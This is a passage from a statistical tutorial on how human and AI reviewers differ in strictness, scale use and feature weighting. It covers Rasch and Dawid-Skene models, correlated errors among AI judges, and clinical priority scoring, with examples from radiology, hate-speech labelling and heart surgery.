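Anchor cases help only if the toxicologist is equally strict on the anchors and on the overdose answers. She may rate answers two points higher than her colleagues would, but only when the answers mention a dose. Anchors about diet would not reveal this, so the analysis would count the extra two points as case severity. The team could check by having other toxicologists rate some of the overdose answers too.

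Random assignment gives every reviewer's pile of cases the same expected severity, so the difference between two reviewers' averages estimates their difference in strictness even if they share no cases. But some piles will still be more serious than others by chance, and it takes many cases for this to even out. Shared cases avoid this problem because their severity cancels out of the comparison. With the components from the worked example, 20 shared cases measure a difference in strictness about as precisely as 113 randomly assigned cases for each reviewer.

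Random assignment leaves interaction and occasion variation in every rating. It also loses the benefit of matching reviewers to cases by expertise, so a team may prefer to randomise only among reviewers qualified to judge the case.

### Skill and thresholds among radiologists

With enough randomly assigned cases and a later outcome to check decisions against, researchers can learn about reviewers' skill as well as their strictness. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays to separate a radiologist's skill, meaning how accurately she can tell who has pneumonia, from her threshold, meaning how suspicious an X-ray must look before she calls it positive. A low threshold is equivalent to strictness in a yes-or-no rating. Poor skill means ranking the cases wrongly, which would appear in the rating equation as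 interaction and occasion variation.

Earlier research often allowed only the threshold to vary. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, for instance, divides variation in doctors' use of imaging into differences in how much their patients would benefit and in the doctors' tendency to test.

Chan and colleagues used 4,663,840 X-rays from emergency departments at 104 US Veterans Health Administration stations, which 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015. The study could compare radiologists who read different X-rays because an X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call, so assignment is close to random among patients who arrive at the same place at similar times. A case counted as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days.

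Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss the same number of cases or fewer, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a case that would have been missed or go to a patient without pneumonia. But the study found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, so they must have been worse at telling which patients had the disease.

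This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that assignment was close to random. The researchers compared 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders across radiologists and found small imbalances. In 44 stations where patients' ages were balanced, the other characteristics were balanced too, and the link between diagnoses and misses was even stronger. The second assumption is that missed pneumonia shows up later. Some patients may have gone to a hospital outside the veterans' system, and others may have developed pneumonia after the X-ray. The findings held when the researchers included only patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system, and when they counted only misses serious enough for hospital admission.

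The researchers needed a more detailed model to measure how much skill and thresholds each mattered. It assumes that each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition, that the signal and condition follow a joint normal distribution, and that the radiologist picks the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms. The estimated correlation between signal and condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm.

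In this model, giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same view of how bad a miss is would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. These percentages depend on the bell curves and on the assumption that radiologists know their own skill, so they are less certain than the finding that radiologists differ in skill.

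The model also explains why less skilled radiologists diagnose more. When misses are harmful and a doctor can't tell who is ill, calling more cases positive is a sensible precaution. In the model, forcing everyone to use the same threshold would therefore cause extra misses that outweigh the false alarms avoided. Combining the signals of two radiologists would close about 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, although the researchers call this an upper bound because colleagues may make similar mistakes.

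A reviewer who flags unusually many chatbot answers could likewise be strict or unsure which answers are dangerous. Telling an unsure reviewer to flag less would let more of the dangerous answers through. But a safety team would struggle to repeat the radiologists' study, because it rarely learns what happened to the people who received the answers it approved.

### Why the same reviewer has to rate a case twice

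Interaction can be separated from occasion variation by having reviewers rate the same cases again. Adding reviewers or cases does not separate them, because every new rating contains both. When a reviewer rates a case a second time, severity, strictness and interaction stay the same, so the difference between the two ratings has a variance of twice the occasion variance. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example rate their cases again, and the squared differences between first and second ratings average 0.8. The occasion variance would then be 0.4, and the remaining 0.93 of the 1.33 residual variance would be interaction, meaning that most of the residual reflects stable differences in how reviewers see particular cases.

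Repeat ratings are a poor way to make scores more reliable, because they average out only the occasion variance:

*error variance = (reviewer + interaction) / n + occasion / (n × ratings per reviewer)*

With these numbers, a second rating from the same reviewer raises the agreement ICC from 0.76 to 0.78, while a rating from a second reviewer raises it to 0.86. Even unlimited ratings from one reviewer would give only 0.80. A team can therefore have reviewers re-rate a small random sample of cases to learn where the residual comes from, and spend the rest of its budget on more reviewers.

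The reviewer should not recognise the repeated case. Someone who remembers giving an answer a 7 may give it another 7 to be consistent, which makes the occasion variance look too small and the interaction too large. The repeats should also fall in different sessions, because ratings from the same session share effects such as fatigue.

AI judges don't have this problem if each run starts without a record of the last one, and repeating their ratings is cheap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses decision studies to choose how many items, prompt wordings and repeat runs to use in such systems within a single computing budget. Repeating the same prompt measures only the variation between runs. A model can give nearly identical ratings each time and still change them when someone rewords the instructions, so the paper recommends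 a small pilot that varies everything that will vary in actual use.

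## What if reviewers use the rating scale differently?

The methods so far treat ratings as ordinary numbers, with equal steps between neighbouring points. On a five-point form, that can be badly wrong. Suppose reviewers of chatbot answers choose between 1 (no concern), 2 (minor error), 3 (could delay care), 4 (could injure) and 5 (could kill). The step from 4 to 5 is surely larger than the step from 1 to 2. An answer rated 1 and 5 also has the same average as one rated 3 twice, although a developer would probably want to look at the first answer again. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, note that evidence rarely supports the assumption of equal steps, and that raters may use a scale differently even when the intraclass correlation is acceptable.

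Strict reviewers also can't rate an answer above 5, so strict and lenient reviewers give more similar ratings to the worst answers than to middling ones. An analysis of the raw numbers would count this as reviewer-by-case interaction, even if the reviewers' standards differ by the same amount on every case.

Reviewers can differ in their thresholds, meaning how serious a case must be before they move up a category. One physician might give a 4 as soon as an injury is conceivable, while another waits until it is likely. Some reviewers avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. Reviewers also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply their ratings rise as cases become more serious. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) discusses strictness and centrality as distortions in the human labels that AI developers use.

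### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, works with the probability of each rating instead of its numerical value. It extends a model for test questions by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains that the basic model covers examinees and test items, and the extended one adds other "facets", such as raters and scoring criteria. For risk ratings, the model is:

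*log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = case severity + reviewer strictness − threshold k*

Here P_k is the probability that the reviewer gives the case a rating of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the rating just below. Their ratio is the odds of the higher rating over the lower one. Every term on the right is in logits, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. Threshold k is the severity at which a reviewer of average strictness is equally likely to give a rating of k or k−1. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and the distances between them are estimated from the data.

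Many papers subtract the reviewer's term and call it "severity", because a severe examiner gives lower marks. Some papers on hate speech and AI safety also subtract the term, even though a higher rating means more harm, so the raters they call "severe" are the lenient ones who flag the least.

If reviewers only decide whether to escalate a case, there is a single threshold. With that threshold at 0, the probability of escalation is 1 / (1 + e^−(severity + strictness)):

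| Case severity | Reviewer with strictness +0.5 | Reviewer with strictness −0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 23 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 5 percentage points |

In both rows, the stricter reviewer's odds of escalating are 2.7 times the other's. But strictness affects decisions most in borderline cases, because both reviewers will escalate a very serious case almost every time. So a safety team that compares its reviewers only on blatant cases will find them nearly identical.

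The same thing happens on longer scales. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, two reviewers with strictness of +1 and −1 would give average ratings of 3.5 and 2.5 to a case with a severity of 0. They would give average ratings of 4.9 and 4.4 to a case with a severity of 4, so the gap shrinks from one point to half a point.

The model assumes that a reviewer's strictness adds the same number of logits to every case, that all reviewers share the same thresholds and discrimination, and that they work independently. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, in the documentation for Linacre's software, describes each rater as an "independent expert" with a personal level of leniency or severity. The reviewers also need shared cases to link them.

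Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat these assumptions as requirements. If the ratings don't fit, they revise the form or question the reviewer's ratings instead of adding terms to the model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that they do this because a comparison between two cases should not depend on which reviewers happened to rate them. Other statisticians prefer a model that describes how reviewers actually behave, even if the results are harder to interpret.

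### Allowing for more differences between reviewers

An ordinal mixed model is the closest relative of the mixed-effects models described earlier. It usually compares all the ratings at or above a point with all those below it:

*log(P(rating ≥ k) / P(rating < k)) = case severity + reviewer strictness − threshold k*

For a yes-or-no rating, this equation is the same as the Rasch model's. The bell curves that the mixed model assumes also pull the estimate for a reviewer with few ratings toward the group average, an effect called shrinkage.

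An analyst can allow for centrality by giving each reviewer separate thresholds. A reviewer who avoids 1 and 5 will have outer thresholds that are far apart. On a five-point scale, the analyst must estimate four numbers per reviewer instead of one, and a reviewer who has never given a 5 provides little information about their top threshold.

The graded response model adds discrimination. When an analyst applies it to reviewers, each reviewer has a discrimination value and a set of thresholds:

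*log(P(rating ≥ k) / P(rating < k)) = discrimination × (case severity − threshold k)*

Suppose two reviewers both have an escalation threshold of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. The first would escalate a case with a severity of 1 with probability 0.88 and a case with a severity of −1 with probability 0.12. For the second, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38. If the two kinds of case were equally common, both reviewers would escalate half of them, so comparing their averages would not reveal the difference in discrimination. The second reviewer resembles the less skilled radiologists in the pneumonia study.

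| Model | What can differ between reviewers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | Strictness | All share the same thresholds and discrimination |
| Ordinal mixed model | Strictness | The same, with severities and strictnesses that follow bell curves |
| Rasch with reviewer-specific thresholds | Strictness and spacing of thresholds | All have the same discrimination |
| Graded response | Thresholds and discrimination | All rate the same underlying quality |

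*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the graded response model to AI judges. It gives a judge four versions of the same task (the original, one with a typo, one with an extra line break and a paraphrase) and estimates thresholds and discrimination for each. A reliable judge should measure the same quality with every version. The paper also notes that the model's scale is arbitrary. Doubling every severity and threshold and halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting the standard deviation of case severity to 1.

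These models still leave out some of the differences in the original rating equation. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even the more flexible Rasch models typically treat a rater as equally severe toward every person or thing rated, regardless of the order of rating. They would miss a toxicologist who is strict only about drug doses, or a reviewer who becomes more lenient as the day goes on.

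Reviewers may also disagree about what makes a case serious. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups annotators who label texts for racism into clusters with similar perspectives, then gives each text a separate severity score for each cluster. Some newer metrics don't use a common scale at all (see the discussion of reviewers' standards).

### How to detect misfit

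An analyst can check a Rasch model by comparing each rating with the one the model predicts. The standardised residual is the difference between the two, divided by the standard deviation the model predicts. Niu and colleagues give a common guideline that fewer than 5% of these residuals should be 2 or more in either direction.

Two statistics summarise the residuals for each reviewer. "Outfit" is the average of the squared standardised residuals. "Infit" gives more weight to cases near the reviewer's thresholds, where ratings are hardest to predict. Both should be close to 1. A value well above 1 means the reviewer's ratings are more erratic than the model predicts, and a value well below 1 means they are too predictable. Guidelines for the acceptable range vary from 0.5–1.5 for ordinary uses to 0.7–1.3 for high-stakes ones.

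Outfit is very sensitive to single unexpected decisions. Suppose the stricter reviewer in the earlier example passes the case with a severity of 3, which she has a 97% probability of escalating under the model. The squared standardised residual is 33, so this one decision adds 0.66 to her outfit over 50 cases. She might have made a slip, or she might have seen something in the case that her colleagues missed, and we can't tell which from outfit alone.

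Niu and colleagues tried the many-facet Rasch model on safety ratings from DICES, a public dataset in which a demographically varied group of people rated adversarial conversations with a chatbot. They analysed five raters' answers ("no", "unsure" or "yes") to six questions about each of 100 conversations. The strictest and most lenient raters differed by 2.49 logits, so for the same question about the same conversation, the strictest rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were about 12 times the most lenient rater's.

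Infit was between 0.89 and 1.16 for all five raters, which suggests that each applied a fairly consistent standard. But "unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so raters were in effect choosing between yes and no. A rater who answers "unsure" may also be expressing doubt rather than a middle level of harm, in which case the three answers are not an ordered scale. The six questions, on topics as different as misinformation and political affiliation, did not appear to measure a single quality, and a factor analysis suggested that they measured three. Good infit for every rater is therefore not enough to show that a single severity score makes sense.

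### Error tables and the Dawid-Skene model

A reviewer may confuse two particular categories in a way that no strictness value describes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes each reviewer with an error table instead. Each row shows how often the reviewer puts cases of one true class into each category. The method doesn't require the categories to have an order, and it can estimate the tables even if nobody knows any case's true class.

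Their data came from five anaesthetists who judged the fitness of 45 patients before surgery. Each anaesthetist read a standard form for each patient and put the patient into one of four classes. One anaesthetist did this three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) describe and reanalyse the data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

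The method works as follows:

1. Guess the probability that each patient belongs to each class, for example from the patient's ratings. A patient with five 1s and two 2s starts with a 71% probability of class 1 and 29% of class 2.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common each class is and how often each anaesthetist gives each rating to patients of each class.
3. Treat the resulting error tables as correct, and update each patient's probabilities. For each class, multiply its frequency by the table entries for the ratings the patient received, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
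4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Pullin and colleagues' estimates can be used to illustrate step 3. When a patient's true class was 2, the anaesthetist who rated everyone three times gave a 2 about 85% of the time. A colleague gave a 2 only 58% of the time and a 3 another 31%. Suppose that a new patient gets a 2 from the first anaesthetist and a 3 from the colleague:

| True class | Frequency | First gives a 2 | Colleague gives a 3 | Product | Probability |
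|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.1080 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.0069 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 1% |

A simple average would be 2.5. The model strongly favours class 2, because the colleague often gives a 3 to such patients.

Error tables require a lot of data because, with four classes, each anaesthetist's table contains twelve free numbers. Class 4 was the most likely class for only one of the 45 patients, so the estimates for that class come mainly from Pullin and colleagues' starting assumptions, which count as about eight imaginary ratings per row. Without such assumptions, the original method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. It also tends to be overconfident. For one patient, the Bayesian version of the model gave class 2 a probability of 62%, while a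 version using a single best estimate of the tables gave it 98%.

The method also needs at least three reviewers unless it has other information. Two reviewers' yes-or-no ratings provide only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the frequency of "yes" cases and two error rates per reviewer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two AI classifiers and started it from 400 human labels.

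Another limitation is that the model treats all cases in a class as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the model with GLAD, which gives each case a difficulty and each annotator a single ability score. GLAD has fewer numbers to estimate, but it assumes that an annotator's errors are symmetric, so it can't describe someone who often raises false alarms but rarely misses anything.

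### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The Dawid-Skene model estimates each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. It assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given a case's true class. If most of a panel learned the same outdated guideline, they will rate the same dangerous answers as safe. The model will probably then classify those answers as safe, overestimate the majority's accuracy, and underestimate the accuracy of a reviewer who correctly objects.

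Even correct error rates aren't enough if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose dangerous and safe answers are equally common, and three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, all flag an answer. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is dangerous are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, they amount to one reviewer, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label, even when given each judge's true error rates.

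Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in nine AI models from seven model families. The main test used 1,000 items in which a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

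*effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Across the study's four datasets, Dawid-Skene and another weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors. These were not safety ratings, and "wrong" meant only that a model disagreed with most people. But the reasons for expecting shared errors, such as overlapping training data, also apply to AI safety judges.

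*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without the independence assumption, when errors can depend on each other in any way, the ratings can only narrow the error rates to a range. A reference standard for some of the cases would help more than another similar judge, because an analyst who knows the true classes of those cases can fill in the error tables by counting.

### From hate speech to AI raters

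Medical examiners, including those for the UK's MRCP examination, used many-facet Rasch models long before AI researchers did. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) was an early application to machine-learning data. In that study, 11,143 crowd workers labeled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit by answering ten questions about each one, on topics from disrespect to calls for genocide. The model combined the answers into one hatefulness score and adjusted for each worker's strictness. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a reference set, which helped to compare the strictness of workers who had rated different comments.

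The scores and the estimates of the workers' strictness each had a reliability of 94%. However, the researchers deliberately included many very hateful and very supportive comments and removed workers whose labels appeared poor. The reliability would probably be lower for ordinary comments and unscreened workers.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators don't have to agree with each other, as long as each is consistent enough for a Rasch model to adjust for their strictness. They trained a language model on the adjusted scores. Predicting the ten answers first and then combining them gave a correlation of 0.843 with the adjusted scores, barely better than the 0.839 from predicting the scores directly. Both methods predict the adjusted scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether those scores are better training labels than simple averages.

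Later researchers have applied the model to AI raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to ratings from people and from language models on the same kind of text summaries. Each group gets its own thresholds, but the two resulting scales can't be compared directly. Sachdeva and Boudol instead placed nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the human scale from the hate-speech data by keeping the human scores for the comments and questions fixed and estimating only the language models' strictness and thresholds.

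All nine models were stricter than the median human annotator. In a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be less strict, with a correlation of 0.52. But strictness also depended on the question. The nine models were more likely than expected to label a comment as hate speech, and generally less likely than expected to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

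On those last three questions, the models' thresholds were out of order when they set their own scale, so at least one of the five answers was never the most likely, however hateful the comment. The models' agreement on the violence question was still fairly high, at 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so an agreement statistic alone would not have revealed the problem. The human ratings had a similar problem on the genocide question, and the dataset's creators reduced its answers to two categories.

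Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions. This made four of the nine models significantly less strict, and in one it cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by almost half. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The baseline is the judgment of crowd workers, so the results can't show whether the models or the workers were wrong about those comments.

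## Which features of a case drive the ratings, and do reviewers weigh them alike?

The models described so far estimate how serious each case is and how strict each reviewer is, but they don't show which features of a case reviewers respond to. A nurse who rates chest-pain patients for urgency will probably respond to their pain, heart tracing, age and so on. If she rates enough patients, a researcher can use regression to find the weights on these features that best predict her ratings. Researchers call this judgment analysis, or policy capturing, because the weights describe the policy she seems to follow.

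### From the lens model to judgment analysis

The method grew out of psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can rarely observe the thing they have to judge, such as the severity of a disease, so they infer it from "cues" that are imperfectly related to it. The cues are like a lens between the person and the thing being judged. The judgment tends to be accurate when each cue's influence on it matches how the cue is related to the truth.

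Brunswik used the model to study visual perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinicians in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the main study, in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a separate regression to each clinician's estimates, using four scores from the test as cues. When he fitted each model to half the patients and used it to predict the clinician's estimates for the other half, the median correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.85. The clinicians weighted the cues differently, and some relied on cues that were poor guides to IQ while others neglected good ones.

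Many later studies use written cases. In one that Dhami and Mumpower describe, 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases. The researchers chose nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, after reading legal guidelines, interviewing judges and watching hearings. They used seven duplicate cases among the 41 to measure each judge's consistency, and kept another seven out of the regression to test its predictions.

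Regressions of this kind show that people use about three features on average, even when more are available. Asking people to state their weights is unreliable. Participants in early studies could not do so accurately, although participants in later studies were quite good at recognising their own weighting policy among several.

### Two reviewers with the same average

Suppose two reviewers rate the urgency of chest-pain patients from 0 to 10. The cases differ in two features, pain at rest and an abnormal heart tracing, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

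*reviewer A's rating = 2 + 4 × pain + 1 × tracing*

*reviewer B's rating = 2 + 1 × pain + 4 × tracing*

| Pain at rest | Abnormal tracing | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both reviewers average 4.5 over the four combinations, so correcting for strictness would change nothing. They give the same rating when a patient has both features or neither, but their ratings differ by 3 points when only one is present. If a hospital gives same-day treatment to everyone rated 6 or more, a patient with pain alone would be treated that day under A's rating but would have to wait under B's.

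Both reviewers follow their own rules exactly, and the difference in their weights explains every gap between their ratings. A model without features would put all of this disagreement in the residual, where it would look like noise.

Estimates of strictness also depend on the mix of cases. If 80% of patients have only pain at rest and 20% have only an abnormal tracing, reviewer A's ratings average 5.4 and reviewer B's average 3.6, so A seems 1.8 points stricter. In a clinic with the opposite mix, B would seem stricter by the same amount.

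### Adding features to the rating model

A joint model estimates the panel's average weights and each reviewer's departures from them at the same time:

*rating = overall mean + feature effects + unexplained case severity + strictness + reviewer-specific departures in feature weights + residual*

The feature effects are the panel's average weights multiplied by the case's features. Unexplained case severity is how much more or less serious the panel finds a case than its features predict, perhaps because of a detail that isn't on the analyst's list. In the example, the average weight is 2.5 for each feature. A's departures from that average are +1.5 for pain and −1.5 for the tracing, and B's are the reverse.

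Statisticians call these departures random slopes. The model treats each reviewer's weight for a feature as a draw from a bell curve around the panel's average weight, as the basic mixed model does with strictness. The toxicologist who rates chatbot answers two points higher when they mention a drug dose would have a departure of about +2 on that feature. A later section describes research that tested which case features explain the ratings in HealthBench.

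The table breaks down the variance for a larger invented panel. The average weights are again 2.5, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1.5 across reviewers. Each feature is present in half the cases, independently of the other. A yes/no feature present in half the cases has a variance of 0.25, so the analyst squares each weight and multiplies by 0.25.

| Term | Calculation | Variance | Share |
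|---|---|---|---|
| Feature effects | 2 × 2.5² × 0.25 | 3.13 | 45% |
| Unexplained case severity | assumed | 1.00 | 15% |
| Strictness | 0.8² | 0.64 | 9% |
| Departures in feature weights | 2 × 1.5² × 0.25 | 1.13 | 16% |
| Residual | assumed | 1.00 | 15% |

Here strictness means how far a reviewer's rating differs from the typical reviewer's on a case with average features. This requires coding each feature as the difference from its average. With the original coding of 0 and 1, the strictness term would describe only cases that have neither feature.

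The basic model would give a case variance of 4.13 and a residual variance of 2.13 for the same panel. Adding the average feature effects splits the case variance into explained and unexplained parts but doesn't change the disagreement between reviewers. The random slopes account for about 53% of the residual variance. The rest includes reactions to features that the analyst didn't record, reactions to particular combinations of features, and variation between occasions.

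Estimating one reviewer's weights takes many cases. Given the residual in the table, the difference between two reviewers' weights for one feature has a standard error of about 0.45 if they share 40 cases and 0.9 if they share 10. Ten shared cases would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between A and B, but not a gap of 1 point. The joint model handles sparse data better than separate regressions because it shrinks uncertain weights toward the panel's average.

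### Who should have heart surgery first?

Medical researchers have used these methods to set priorities for surgery. In *Assessment of priority for coronary revascularisation procedures*, Naylor, Basinski and colleagues (1990) asked 16 heart specialists to rate 438 invented patients who had diseased coronary arteries and might need a procedure to restore blood flow. The specialists rated the longest acceptable wait on a seven-point scale, from 1 for emergency surgery to 7 for a delay of up to six months.

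At least 12 of the 16 specialists agreed on a single rating for only about 1% of the cases. A second paper on the panel, *Placing patients in the queue for coronary revascularization* (Naylor, Basinski and colleagues, 1990), grouped the ratings into three categories: prompt treatment, a place on the waiting list, or no procedure. At least 12 specialists then agreed on 59.4% of the cases, and all 16 agreed on 11.4%. The average gap between the highest and lowest ratings was equivalent to two weeks of waiting for patients with very unstable angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) and more than three months for patients with stable angina.

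Even so, the individual specialists had less effect on the ratings, on average, than clinical features such as the severity of the angina or the narrowing of major arteries. This is limited evidence of agreement, because reviewers with the same average rating can still disagree about particular patients, as A and B do.

The three features that mattered most were the severity and stability of the angina, the state of the arteries on an X-ray, and the results of non-invasive tests. For most cases, a prediction from these three was within 0.25 points of a prediction from all the features, so the other features added little for the panel as a whole. No single formula could predict every specialist's rating that closely, because the 16 specialists rarely agreed.

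In *What is a safe waiting time for coronary-artery bypass-surgery* (Kee, 1997), 33 clinicians rated 50 written cases based on a random sample of patients who had had the operation. On average, an individual doctor's own estimates of how much each patient would benefit explained 55% of the variance in the waiting times that doctor considered safe and 56% of the variance in the priority they gave. Adding the patients' clinical and other characteristics raised these figures to 83% and 86%.

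These high figures for individual doctors don't imply that the doctors agree, because features could explain all the variance in two doctors' ratings even if the doctors weighed those features differently. The figures may also be somewhat too high, because adding any predictor, even an irrelevant one, improves the fit to the cases used to build the model. About a quarter of the doctors weighed patients' demographic and lifestyle characteristics differently when judging safe waiting time than when judging priority.

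Averaging the ratings before running the regression hides disagreement between reviewers. *Using judgement analysis to identify dietitians' referral prioritisation for assessment* reports that features of written referrals explained 95.7% of the variance in the average judgment of 50 dietitians, but averaging had already cancelled out most of their individual differences. The study also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.98 between dietitians but only 0.8 between a dietitian's own repeated ratings. On equally varied cases, single ratings can't agree better with other people's ratings than with the same person's repeats. The 0.98 may therefore describe the average of all 50 dietitians, which would be that reliable even if the correlation for single dietitians' ratings were about 0.5.

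### How weights become priority scores

Naylor and colleagues turned their results into a numerical scoring system. In Ontario, each patient waiting for bypass surgery gets an urgency score that corresponds to a maximum recommended wait, according to *Triage for coronary artery bypass graft surgery in Canada*. New Zealand's criteria for bypass surgery followed earlier work in Auckland that used a method based on Naylor's ratings. *The New Zealand priority criteria project. Part 2* reports that cardiologists and surgeons there also agreed on a threshold score to represent a reasonable level of service.

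The Western Canada Waiting List project extended the approach to other kinds of care. Its 19 partner organisations covered cataract surgery, general surgery, hip and knee replacement, MRI scans and children's mental health, according to *A systematic review of patient prioritization tools in non-emergency healthcare services*. A panel of experts chose the criteria in each area and used them to rate consecutive patients from their own practices. The project then used linear statistical models to develop scores from 0 to 100.

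*Development of key performance indicators to evaluate centralized intake* lists the seven items in the tool for hip and knee replacement: pain on motion, pain at rest, ability to walk, other functional limits, abnormal findings, potential for the disease to progress, and ability to work, care for dependents and live independently. The project also had to decide what its scores should measure. Hadorn (2000) proposed in *Setting priorities for waiting lists* that severity should mean the degree of suffering, limits to activities or risk of death. Urgency would combine severity with the expected benefit of treatment and the natural course of the condition. Under this definition, if two patients have the same severe pain but surgery can help only one of them, that patient's case is more urgent.

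Using real patients avoids some problems of invented cases, but it makes reviewers harder to compare if they share no patients. A clinician who fills in the checklist and also judges overall urgency may mark the pain as worse because the patient seems urgent. The features would then appear to explain more of the urgency rating than they actually do.

One way to turn weights into a score is to rescale them so that a patient with every feature at its worst gets 100. In the chest-pain example, the average weights are equal, so pain at rest and an abnormal tracing would be worth 50 points each. Reviewer A's weights would give 80 and 20, and reviewer B's would give 20 and 80. Averaging the weights gives patients with the same features the same score, but the result is a compromise that neither reviewer holds.

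Clinicians may still depart from the score. *They Are Not Going to Be Happy* (2026) describes a Dutch hospital that introduced urgency scores to reduce variation in waiting times but left physicians discretion over the urgency they assign, which can bring back differences between reviewers. Some hospitals' scores also count the time a patient has already waited (*Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*), so they measure more than clinical urgency.

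### When features occur together

If every patient with pain at rest also had an abnormal tracing, and no one else did, A and B would give every patient the same rating, either 2 or 7, and no analysis could recover their different weights. Real features are rarely so closely linked, but a strong correlation is enough to hide most of the disagreement.

| Correlation between the two features | Patients with only one feature | Correlation between A's and B's ratings |
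|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.92 |

The table assumes that half the patients have each feature. If the correlation between the features were 0.8, A and B would seem to agree very well but would still differ by 3 points on one patient in ten. The standard error of each weight would also be about 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated features.

A researcher can avoid the problem by inventing cases in which the features are uncorrelated. But this makes some combinations far more common than they are in practice, and reviewers may rate strange cases differently from ordinary ones. Brunswik thought that researchers should sample cases from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, an approach called representative design. Dhami and Mumpower note that few studies of judgment do this. A compromise is to use mostly realistic cases and add a small set in which only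 one of two linked features is present.

A weighted sum can also fit well without describing how a person decides. Suppose a third reviewer gives a 7 if either feature is present and a 2 otherwise. The best additive model gives each feature a weight of 2.5 and explains 67% of the variance in her ratings over the four combinations. But it predicts an 8.25 for a patient with both features, whom she would rate a 7. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people combine information, and other researchers have described some decisions well with simple rules that may use only one cue.

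### What written cases leave out

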